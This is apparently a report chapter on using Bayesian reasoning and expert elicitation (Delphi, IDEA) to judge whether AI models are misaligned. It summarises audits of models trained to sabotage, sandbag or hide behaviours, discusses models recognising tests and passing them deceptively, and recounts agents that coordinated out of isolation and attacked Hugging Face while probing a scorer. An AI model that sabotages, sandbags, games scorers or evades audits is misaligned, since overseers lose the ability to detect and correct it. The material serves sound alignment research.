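Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of the audit that the AI company Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor had two hours to reach a verdict and identified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because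 averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the ones that showed sabotage.

The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they were doing, which makes this an easy case. There were also only three of them, and an audit that missed 63% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

The auditor gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company. This is a posterior, so it reflects his prior as well as the evidence. If he started from even odds, 97% would imply a likelihood ratio of about 32. The same evidence would raise a 10% prior to about 78%.

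A team led by the UK government's AI Security Institute made the task much harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that conceal their abilities in tests ("sandbagging"). A "red team" prepared two sandbaggers and three benign models, and gave some of them odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. After 160 person-hours, the "blue team" had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three benign models. A second phase, in which the blue team could also train the models, raised the number it classified correctly from one to two out of five.

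In the first phase, the blue team accused half the sandbaggers and all the benign models. Taken at face value, these rates make an accusation evidence that a model is benign, but Taylor and colleagues warn against calculating detection rates from so few models and a single blue team.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has a larger sample of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the behaviour each time. With the best tool, one of the guesses was right in 58.0% of runs. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, and the types differed only in how the researchers had trained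 them.

If we treat these as detection rates for misalignment and assume that aligned models pass 95% of the time, a pass would lower a 10% prior probability of misalignment to 4.7% at the 58.0% rate and to 8.3% at the 22.2% rate. We have to assume the 95% because every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the results contain no false-alarm rate and supply only one of the two likelihoods.

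It is also unclear whether any of these models resemble one that became misaligned by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs are easier to audit, because narrow training changes a small part of a model in ways that investigators can find, while natural misalignment may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues think models trained to sandbag could be either harder or easier to catch than accidental sandbaggers. They could be harder to catch because direct training lets a model underperform without reasoning about it in writing, which removes a clue that an accidental sandbagger might leave. They could be easier to catch because a sandbagger with aims of its own might adapt to the investigation and resist it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that the results of studying such models' internals depend strongly and unpredictably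 on the training recipe. This counts against choosing one set of trained models and treating its detection rate as the rate for naturally misaligned models.

An expert can include this doubt in her likelihood. Suppose she thinks natural misalignment is equally likely to be easy or hard to catch, and that a misaligned model passes an audit 20% of the time if it is easy and 80% of the time if it is hard. Her likelihood is then 0.5, as in the worked example. But a pass is itself evidence that misalignment is hard to catch, so she should expect a misaligned model that has passed once to pass again with probability 0.68. Two passes therefore lower the 10% prior probability of misalignment to about 4.0%, rather than the 3.0% she would get by treating the audits as independent. This applies even if the audits use completely different methods.

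### Models that recognise tests

The better a schemer is at recognising tests, the closer its probability of passing is to an aligned model's, and the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1.

Suppose a misaligned model would pass an audit half the time if it didn't recognise it as one. Suppose also that, with probability 0.8, it recognises the audit and copies an aligned model, which passes 95% of the time. Its overall chance of passing is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, so a pass lowers the probability of misalignment only from 10% to 9.1%. The 0.8 is the probability that the model both recognises the audit and acts on that recognition. Researchers have measured how often models recognise audits much better than how often they act on it.

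Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest among its own models. A score of 0.89 does not mean that a model recognises 89% of tests. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted. The bound holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

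Counting how often models mention that they may be in a test gives a lower bound on how often they suspect it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests, but warns that models may be aware without mentioning it. *SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark in which models face hazardous tasks in chat or while controlling a simulated robot. The visible reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes with continuous robot control. Most of the episodes with signs of suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

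The evidence on whether models act on their suspicions is mixed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on the outcome. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in what looked like a test, and then went ahead anyway. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* also cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of testing made it more likely to misbehave in some cases. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

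These studies mostly measure ordinary models, but the likelihood concerns a misaligned one. A model that isn't hiding misaligned goals has no reason to change its behaviour when it detects a test, so a weak effect of test awareness in ordinary models is poor evidence that the effect would be weak in a scheming model.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, a failure can also be weaker evidence of misalignment. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has realised that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Navaie suggests that a pass may be evidence of deceptive alignment, which is possible if schemers take more care than honest models do. But a pass is very weak evidence of this if aligned models pass 95% of the time. Even if schemers always pass, the likelihood ratio is only 1.05, which raises a 10% prior on scheming to about 10.5%.

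Developers and reviewers argue about this likelihood, sometimes without giving it a number. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has separate sections for prior expectations, the results of the alignment assessment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report and disagreed mainly about the assessment's sensitivity, the probability that it would detect any misalignment present. METR thought that the model's awareness of testing might have weakened the results, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining is reasonable if the evaluator thinks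 the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Rival explanations and the Hugging Face incident

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, but "not misaligned" usually includes several, because it covers every other way the evidence could have come about.

Researchers have used strange answers to open-ended questions as a sign that training on harmful material has made a model broadly misaligned. *Position* (2026) describes models trained on harmless preferences, aesthetic in one case and scatological in the other. By the usual scoring, 5.88% and 4.52% of their coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.01% in an earlier study that trained models on deliberately bad code. The experiments are not perfectly comparable, but a rate of about 5% is very weak evidence about whether a model's training data were malicious.

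The problem is harder with a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, so the attack may be weaker evidence of dangerous aims than its scale suggests.

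At least three explanations are possible. The agents may have sought power, sought a high score by any available means, or misjudged what the evaluation allowed. The probabilities below are invented. An analyst would ask an expert to fill in the first three columns.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of such an attack | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 10% | 20% | 23% |
| Seeking a high score | 27% | 20% | 62% |
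| Misjudging what was allowed | 63% | 2% | 15% |

The attack is ten times as probable under power-seeking as under misjudgment of the rules, and equally probable under power-seeking and seeking a high score. Against the two rivals combined, the likelihood ratio for power-seeking is about 2.7. This ratio depends on how the expert divides her prior between the rivals, so even a likelihood ratio can contain a hidden prior. An analyst who forgot about score-seeking and gave its share of the prior to misjudgment would use a ratio of ten and put the probability of power-seeking at 53% instead of 23%.

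Lund and Iyer say in a footnote that such a list must include every explanation to which the person gives any probability. Experts from different camps are likely to draw up different lists, so the analyst should agree on one with the panel before asking for numbers. The result also depends on how misalignment is defined. With the invented figures, the probability that these agents were misaligned is 85% if the definition includes seeking a high score by forbidden means, but 23% if it covers only power-seeking.

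METR's judgment about motive should shift belief from power-seeking towards score-seeking, but only to the extent that a power-seeking agent would have left different messages. Training offers some independent support for the score-seeking explanation. Writing about cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that give models an incentive to misbehave.

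Counting the 700 attacking agents as 700 pieces of evidence would also be a serious mistake. They were exchanging messages, and once some had begun the attack, others were more likely to join whatever their aims. Multiplying together 700 likelihood ratios of even 2.7 would produce near-certainty, when the attack is closer to a single observation for this purpose.

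## How Delphi collects anonymous estimates over several rounds

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire privately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Experts who judge the same audit or incident on their own often give different estimates, partly because each has thought of something the others missed. The questionnaires let them share what they know without a meeting, where the most senior or talkative person might sway the rest.

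Dalkey and Helmer of RAND describe an experiment with Delphi in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), which Khodyakov (2023) lists as the first journal article on the method. They sought "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts" through a series of detailed questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. Consensus is a risky aim because a panel can agree on a wrong answer.

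### The procedure and the biases it targets

Suppose a panel is answering the earlier question about whether a company's research assistant will insert a fault that gets an AI system through a safety check. The facilitator, who runs the exercise without giving estimates, first sends every panelist the same question, definitions and evidence, to keep differences in reading from looking like differences in judgment. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) recommends a panel of 5 to 20 people whose knowledge covers different parts of the problem.

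In classical Delphi, the first round has no fixed questions. Panelists list the issues they think matter, and the facilitator turns the lists into a questionnaire. Most studies skip this round to save effort, but it is worth keeping for misalignment because panelists can suggest rival explanations before anyone gives a number. In the Hugging Face example, leaving out one explanation raised the probability of power-seeking from 23% to 53%.

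Each panelist then gives an estimate privately, so nobody can anchor on the first number spoken or defer to a famous colleague. The facilitator should also ask for reasons. In the classical version, only people with extreme estimates have to give reasons, but Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone, because people can reach similar estimates for different reasons. Two panelists may both say 5%, one because she thinks the model has no hidden aims and the other because he trusts the monitoring. If the monitoring turns out to be weak, only his estimate should change.

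Rowe and Wright also advise asking for frequencies where possible, because people reason about them better than about probabilities. In one study, students were overconfident about individual answers but accurate about how many they had got right. Frequency questions suit likelihoods, as in "Of 100 misaligned models, how many would pass this audit?" They are riskier for the prior on a single model, because the answer to "How many of 100 such models are misaligned?" is a rate across training runs rather than a probability for that model.

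Next, the facilitator sends everyone the median estimate, the quartiles (which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers) and the reasons, without names. This lets panelists judge an argument without knowing whose it is, although in a field as small as AI safety they may recognise a colleague's favourite argument anyway. The facilitator can paraphrase the reasons to better hide who wrote them, but this may distort what the writers meant.

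The panelists then revise their estimates, and anonymity lets them change their minds without embarrassment. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it.

The facilitator stops when the answers stabilize, even if they are still far apart. Rowe and Wright think three rounds are usually enough. One study they cite found that accuracy improved until the third round and then declined, and another found that it improved until the fourth and then levelled off. More rounds also cause more experts to drop out. If panelists have fundamental reasons for their different estimates, Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to add rounds to force a consensus. The final result is the mean or median of the last round's estimates, weighted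 equally.

### Evidence on accuracy

Researchers have compared Delphi with two simpler ways of using a group. One is to average the estimates of people who never interact, and the other is to hold an ordinary meeting. Rowe and Wright counted the studies on each side:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi more accurate | Delphi less accurate | No clear difference | Depended on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
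| Averaging separate estimates | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary meetings | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The evidence for Delphi is weaker than the 12 to 2 score suggests. Only five of the 12 studies found a statistically significant improvement, and two of those may have used the same data. The other seven found that Delphi was better more often than not, or only under certain conditions. Rowe and Wright acknowledge that the gain in accuracy is not always large and may not be worth the time and expense.

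Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. The closest alternative is the nominal group technique, in which panelists discuss their estimates between private rounds. Two studies found this technique more accurate than Delphi, three found no notable difference, and one found Delphi more accurate. It is therefore unclear whether panelists should talk to each other. The IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi described in the next section, lets them.

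Two of the conditional results are discouraging for using Delphi on misalignment questions. In one experiment, Delphi improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would, and the question about the research assistant is of the second kind. In another, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields, but less accurate on other questions. Questions about a highly capable schemer may fall outside an alignment researcher's expertise, since nobody has knowingly studied one.

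The experiments also did not closely resemble real expert panels. Researchers generally recruited students, asked them almanac questions such as the diameter of Jupiter, and showed them only the group's average between rounds. Experts who read each other's reasons might gain more from Delphi, or they might ignore the feedback because they start with firmer opinions. The available studies give a modest reason to prefer Delphi to a meeting, but we can't infer from them how accurate it would be on misalignment.

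### Why convergence is not accuracy

Opinions nearly always move closer together during a Delphi. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in most cases a wide initial spread shrinks with every round. This may happen because people learn from each other, or because they dislike disagreeing with the group. Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975) argues that Delphi produces "manipulated group suggestion" instead of real consensus.

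Suppose ten experts estimate what percentage of saboteurs an audit will catch in a coming exercise. Eight say 80% and two say 30%, so the mean is 70%. The true figure turns out to be 30%. The table shows what happens if different experts move halfway towards the first-round mean.

| Who moves | The eight say | The two say | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Everyone | 75% | 50% | 70% |
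| Only the two | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Only the eight | 75% | 30% | 66% |

As experts revise their estimates toward the panel's mean, the gap between the majority and the minority narrows. When the minority is closer to the truth, the mean becomes more accurate only if the majority moves a larger fraction of the way than the minority does. If everyone moves the same fraction, the estimates are closer together but the mean is as wrong as before.

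Showing the panel its median can make its estimate less accurate. The median is 80%, so the eight learn that they agree with the panel and have no reason to reconsider. Only the two are outside the middle half of the answers. If they move halfway to the median in each of two further rounds, they will say 55% and then 67.5%, and the panel's mean will rise to 77.5%, which is further from the truth than the mean of the first answers.

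Delphi works best when the panelists who know most change their estimates least. One theory is that well-informed panelists usually keep their estimates while the others move towards the average. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright, the panelists who were most accurate in the first round did change their estimates less, and the group's average improved. A rival theory is that confident panelists change their estimates less, whether or not they know more. One study found that confident panelists did change less, but Rowe and Wright's experiment did not. On misalignment, an expert who says 0.1% and one who says 50% may be equally confident, and the procedure doesn't show which of them should change their estimate.

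The kind of feedback also affects whether panelists change their forecasts and whether the changes improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright gave some panelists only the group's averages, some only other people's reasons, and some no feedback before asking them to forecast again. Panelists who read reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. The other two groups made larger changes that did not tend to improve accuracy. Two other studies found that feedback, usually just averages, was no better than asking people to reconsider on their own, and possibly worse.

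In the audit example, the two dissenters might explain that the saboteurs in this exercise were trained to hide, unlike those in the exercises the majority remembers. That would be a good reason for the eight to lower their estimates, and they could not have learned it from the median alone. The facilitator should keep the first-round answers and ask anyone who changes their estimate which argument persuaded them. If they can't name one, their move towards the group is weak evidence that the group is right.

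### The 2026 Delphi on AI risks

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published the largest relevant Delphi, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2026. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered questionnaires in September, October and November 2025, with 214 completing all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Between rounds, the organisers showed them histograms of the answers, along with anonymous comments and summaries of those comments.

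The experts assessed 24 categories of risk, but estimated the severity of harm only in categories where they claimed expertise. For misalignment, 125 of them did. For each of these categories, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

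The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. The figures for the two categories closest to misalignment were:

| Category | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
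|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | about 17% | 9% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |

(The 17% is the 9% plus the reported drop of 8 percentage points.) The second category is much broader than misalignment. It covers capabilities such as deception, cyberattack and self-replication, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned systems or accidents.

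The drop from 17% to 9% is between scenarios, not between rounds. The paper's main results give one set of severity figures without comparing rounds, so they don't show whether the experts converged on misalignment. Some participants did respond to each other. For example, one expert scored competition between developers higher after reading other people's comments. To save time, the organisers pre-filled each person's previous answers, so an expert whose estimate didn't change may have reconsidered it or just left it alone.

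The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. A mean of 17% could come from a panel in which everyone says 17%, or from one in which a third say 50% and the rest say 0.5%. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but this shows uncertainty about the panel's mean, not the range of individual answers. According to the study, experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, and disagreed more about misalignment than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. A later section examines why experts on AI risk fail to converge.

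Some of the disagreement on misalignment was about what counts as misalignment. One expert said the harm came from human values built into the model, "not because AI has its own goals". Another objected that this view treats AI agency too much like human agency. They would count a coding agent as misaligned if it deleted a company's database table while carrying out its assigned task, because it was pursuing a subgoal that conflicted with what people wanted. These two experts could give different probabilities even if they agreed on every fact about a model.

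The definition of catastrophe causes a similar problem. The $100 billion threshold is a tenth of the damage Carlsmith required for a high-impact failure, and an expert who thinks mainly about money will count much less severe events as catastrophes than one who thinks about a million deaths. The researchers acknowledge that the levels of harm may not be equivalent. They also warn that specialists who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that these specialists have no track record as forecasters. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments gave AI catastrophe by 2030 a probability between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between their estimates and the specialists' comes from who was asked.

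### Using the figures in a Bayesian assessment

The 17% is a forecast about the world, so it can't serve as a developer's prior for its own model. If a developer used it anyway and its model then passed a test with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 2, Bayes' rule would give about 9%. This number has no clear meaning, because one model's test result is very weak evidence about whether misaligned AI, built by anyone, will cause a catastrophe by 2030.

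Misaligned AI can't cause a catastrophe unless some system is misaligned, so anyone who gives the catastrophe a 17% chance must give at least a 17% chance to a misaligned system existing by 2030. But misalignment here includes reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Existing systems already do this, so that lower bound is not useful.

The survey also contains no likelihoods, because nobody asked the experts how probable an audit result would be if a model were misaligned. The drop from 17% to 9% roughly halves the odds, as a test result with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 2 would, but it reflects the experts' judgment of how much mitigations would help, not how strongly any evidence supports a hypothesis.

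Combining the categories' probabilities would also be a mistake. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The study's press release on GlobeNewswire (2026) warns against this calculation because the categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact.

An analyst can still use the survey as a cross-check. Suppose a panelist's estimates for individual models, their deployment and the resulting harm together imply a 0.1% probability of the catastrophe the survey describes. The facilitator can ask her why her estimate is so far below the survey's average, and she may find that she overlooked a step or have a good reason to disagree. The survey's written comments are also useful because they include explanations and routes to harm that a smaller panel might miss.

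Delphi itself can elicit priors and likelihoods if the facilitator asks for both before an audit and circulates the reasons for each separately.

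## How the IDEA protocol elicits intervals and revised estimates

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi with a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. In a classical Delphi, the panelists never talk to each other, so an expert who has misread the question may not find out, and nobody can ask a colleague to explain an argument. In the IDEA protocol, experts also give a range around their best guess to show how sure they are.

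IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions, and researchers have since used it in conservation, engineering and political forecasting. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to run it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

### Two private estimates and a discussion

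The guide recommends 10 to 20 panelists with varied backgrounds. Anyone who understands the questions can take part, because age, experience, publications and colleagues' recommendations are poor predictors of who will estimate well.

In the Investigate step, each expert spends about two weeks researching the questions, then sends in a first estimate. Experts may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but not each other. Where possible, the facilitator holds back background data until after this round, because people anchor on numbers that come with a question, even irrelevant ones. The analyst then corrects obvious errors, such as a proportion entered as a percentage, and sends everyone a graph of the estimates, labeled by codename.

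In the Discuss step, the facilitator picks out contrasting estimates and asks what could make the true value high or low. The experts compare how they read the question and challenge each other's evidence, by email, on a call or in a workshop. Each expert then makes a second private estimate.

The analyst usually combines the experts' estimates by averaging their low values, best guesses and high values separately, with equal weights. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that this method did worse than combining whole probability distributions in two large comparisons, but they keep it because it is simple and panelists understand it.

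In the guide's example, a group estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would count per two-minute tow at one site on the Great Barrier Reef. All but one expert said 0.5 or fewer, but the other estimate was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, compared with a true figure of 0.14.

The facilitator doesn't try to make the experts agree. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues argue that groups seeking consensus are prone to overconfidence and groupthink, and that nobody can later check how they arrived at their number. If the experts' estimates are averaged instead, anyone can check the calculation, and the individual estimates stay on record. That record matters a lot for misalignment. If half a panel says 0.1% and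 the other half says 50%, an agreed figure of 5% would hide the disagreement, which the developer most needs to know about.

Discussion makes the panel less anonymous, since people who defend an estimate may reveal that it is theirs. Keeping the second estimate private lets them disagree with a dominant colleague without saying so. Discussion could also lead everyone to make the same mistakes, which averaging would not cancel out. But in data from a forecasting tournament, Hanea and colleagues report that the correlation between panelists' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion.

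### The question format

Suppose a panel is estimating a rate: of 100 networks trained by the same recipe from different random starting points, how many would have a defined conflicting disposition? In IDEA's four-step format, each expert gives, in this order:

1. the lowest plausible number
2. the highest plausible number
3. a best guess
4. their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values, from 50% to 100%.

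The protocol asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to add and subtract a little to get the ends of the range, which makes it too narrow. Starting with the extremes makes them think about how the answer could be very low or very high. The word "plausible" discourages useless answers such as 0 and 100. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside their own range, which experts rarely believe.

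Hemming and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, who found that experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level for a range, and the analyst rescaled it afterwards, than when the analyst asked for a range at a fixed level, such as 90%.

To elicit the probability of a single event, IDEA uses three steps and omits the confidence question. *The Intelligence Game* (Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues, 2012) gives the wording used in the forecasting tournament. Participants first thought of reasons why the event was likely and gave their highest probability, then thought of reasons why it was unlikely and gave their lowest. Finally, they weighed the evidence and gave a best guess.

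### Rescaling the intervals

If one expert is 60% sure of her range and another is 95% sure of his, the widths of their ranges aren't comparable. The analyst therefore converts every range to the same confidence level, usually 80% or 90%. With L for the lowest value, U for the highest, B for the best guess, C for the expert's confidence and S for the common level, the formulas are:

new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

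new upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert's lowest value for the rate is 2%, her best guess is 10%, her highest is 30%, and she is 60% confident that the true rate lies between the lowest and highest values. To convert this to a 90% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The upper bound becomes 10% + 20% × 1.5 = 40%. The lower bound becomes 10% − 8% × 1.5 = −2%, which is impossible for a rate, so the analyst sets it to zero.

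This will happen often with small probabilities. When an analyst rescales from 60% to 90%, the lower bound falls below zero whenever the expert's lowest value is less than a third of her best guess. People often think about rare events in factors of ten. If an expert's best guess is 0.1%, with a range from 0.01% to 1%, her rescaled interval runs from zero to 1.45%. She would get the same interval if her lowest value had been one in a billion, so the rescaling erases a difference that could matter a great deal to her.

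A lower bound of zero is also a much stronger claim than the expert made. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a prior of zero, so an analyst who calculates a posterior from the lower bound will get zero even after a test result that strongly indicates misalignment. One solution is to stretch the range on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, which keeps the stretched bounds above zero and below one. With the same factor of 1.5, the first expert's range becomes roughly 0.9% to 46%.

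The upper bound also depends on how the range is rescaled. If the expert's uncertainty followed a normal distribution, going from 60% to 90% confidence would multiply the distances between the best estimate and the bounds by about 1.95 rather than 1.5, and the upper bound would be 49% instead of 40%. Hemming and colleagues defend the simple formula because its main purpose is to let experts compare their ranges during the discussion, and because other methods barely change the graphs. They also tell experts to correct any rescaled range that doesn't match their beliefs. This defence is reasonable for starfish counts, but a developer who bases a decision on the upper bound should find out whether the expert meant 40% or 49%.

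### What an interval around a probability means

An interval around a rate has a clear meaning. The expert who gave 2% to 30% is 60% sure that the share of networks with the disposition lies in that range, and a company could in principle check whether it does by training many networks.

An interval around the probability that one particular model is misaligned is harder to interpret. The model either has the conflicting aims or it doesn't, so there is no true value between 2% and 30% for the expert to be confident about. This is why the three-step format has no confidence question. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that critics can fault these bounds for lacking an operational definition. They ask for bounds mainly because thinking about them improves the best guess, and they treat the width as a rough sign of how unsure the expert is. They mostly ignore the bounds when scoring forecasts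 of single events.

In a Bayesian assessment, the three-step format suits the prior probability that a particular model is misaligned, and the four-step format the likelihoods, because experts can state those as frequencies.

The analyst can also use the bounds to see which input deserves more work. In the earlier example, the prior was 10%, misaligned models passed the audit half the time, and a pass lowered the probability of misalignment to 5.5%. If the expert's range for the pass rate of misaligned models is 30% to 80%, the posterior could range from 3.4% to 8.6%. If her range for the prior is 2% to 30%, the posterior could range from 1.1% to 18.4%, so here the panel should spend its time on the prior.

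The best guess can also mislead. Hemming and colleagues don't define it, so one expert may give the value she thinks most likely while another gives an average, and these can be very different when the range is lopsided. Suppose the expert's 10% is her most likely value for the rate, and the analyst represents her beliefs with a beta distribution, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. If the curve peaks at 10% and has 60% of its probability between 2% and 30%, its mean is about 26%. If a company trains only one network by this recipe, that mean is the probability that the network has the disposition.

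The expert may find 26% absurd, because the four questions don't establish how she splits the remaining 40% of her belief between values below 2% and values above 30%. The safest approach is to ask her directly for the probability that a single network has the disposition, and then resolve any conflict with her answers about the rate.

### Tests of the protocol

The most detailed test is the study that supplied the starfish example, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018). The researchers asked 76 people 14 questions about future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and coral trout catches. They divided them at random into eight groups, and 58 people stayed for the second round. The researchers eventually learned the answers to 13 questions.

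Second estimates were usually better. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall and eight less accurate. Six of the eight groups also became more accurate, although the changes were small. The intervals became better calibrated too, with the typical group's 80% intervals containing the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. The second figure is close to the ideal 80%, but the increase amounts to only one more question out of 13.

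Some of the largest gains came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had apparently confused the number of starfish with the percentage of the reef covered by coral, and revised an estimate of 60 starfish to 0.6. But people mostly kept their first answers, changing a median of three best guesses out of 13. This is some reassurance against groupthink, but it also means many people learned little from the discussion or ignored it.

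Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. The clearest difference was that women's 80% intervals typically contained the truth 81% of the time and men's 61%, partly because women gave wider ranges. But when asked to recommend experts, participants had named more than twice as many men as women. The average estimate from all 58 people was no better than that of a typical group of five to nine.

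IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, set up the forecasting tournament in 2011. It provides evidence about single events, such as whether the Taliban would begin official talks by a certain date. Wintle and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. Among people who revised their forecasts, second-round scores were 23% better. In the first year, the four Australian groups beat a simple average of analysts' forecasts by 51% and the three US groups beat it by 10%, compared with 47% for a prediction market run by the same team. The Australians answered different questions, so their result is only loosely comparable with the others. Hanea, McBride and colleagues later reported in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (2017) that the method performed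 well relative to both an equally weighted average and a prediction market.

These results don't prove that discussion caused the improvement. The reef study had no control group that reconsidered its answers without discussion, and in some of the Delphi experiments, reconsidering alone worked about as well as feedback. The 23% also covers only people who chose to revise, who may have had more to correct. Still, the evidence favours letting experts talk and then asking them again in private, at least for questions whose answers become known within a year or so.

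### Experts on AI-enabled cybercrime

The risk management organisation SaferAI has applied IDEA to cybercrime. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how much a language model would help a criminal group trying to develop malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated the group's chance of success without a model at 25%. The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, in order of difficulty. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest the model could solve.

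Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts, seven of whom finished, and discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. On average, the experts thought the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The experts worked in two groups, which reached very different conclusions. For the hardest task, the three published estimates from Group A were 70%, 70% and 75%, and both from Group B were 38%. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought puzzles are much tidier than real attacks, and that few criminals would know how to use the model well.

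The estimates for the second-hardest task show what the discussion did:

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 52% to 58% |
| B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% | 33.5% to 33% |

Within each group, the estimates moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' means grew from about 18 to 25 percentage points. An analyst who had run only one group would have seen near agreement and might have trusted its answer. With five people, the split could be partly chance, but it is a good reason to run at least two separate groups on any question about misalignment, and to have them exchange arguments only after each has given its second estimates.

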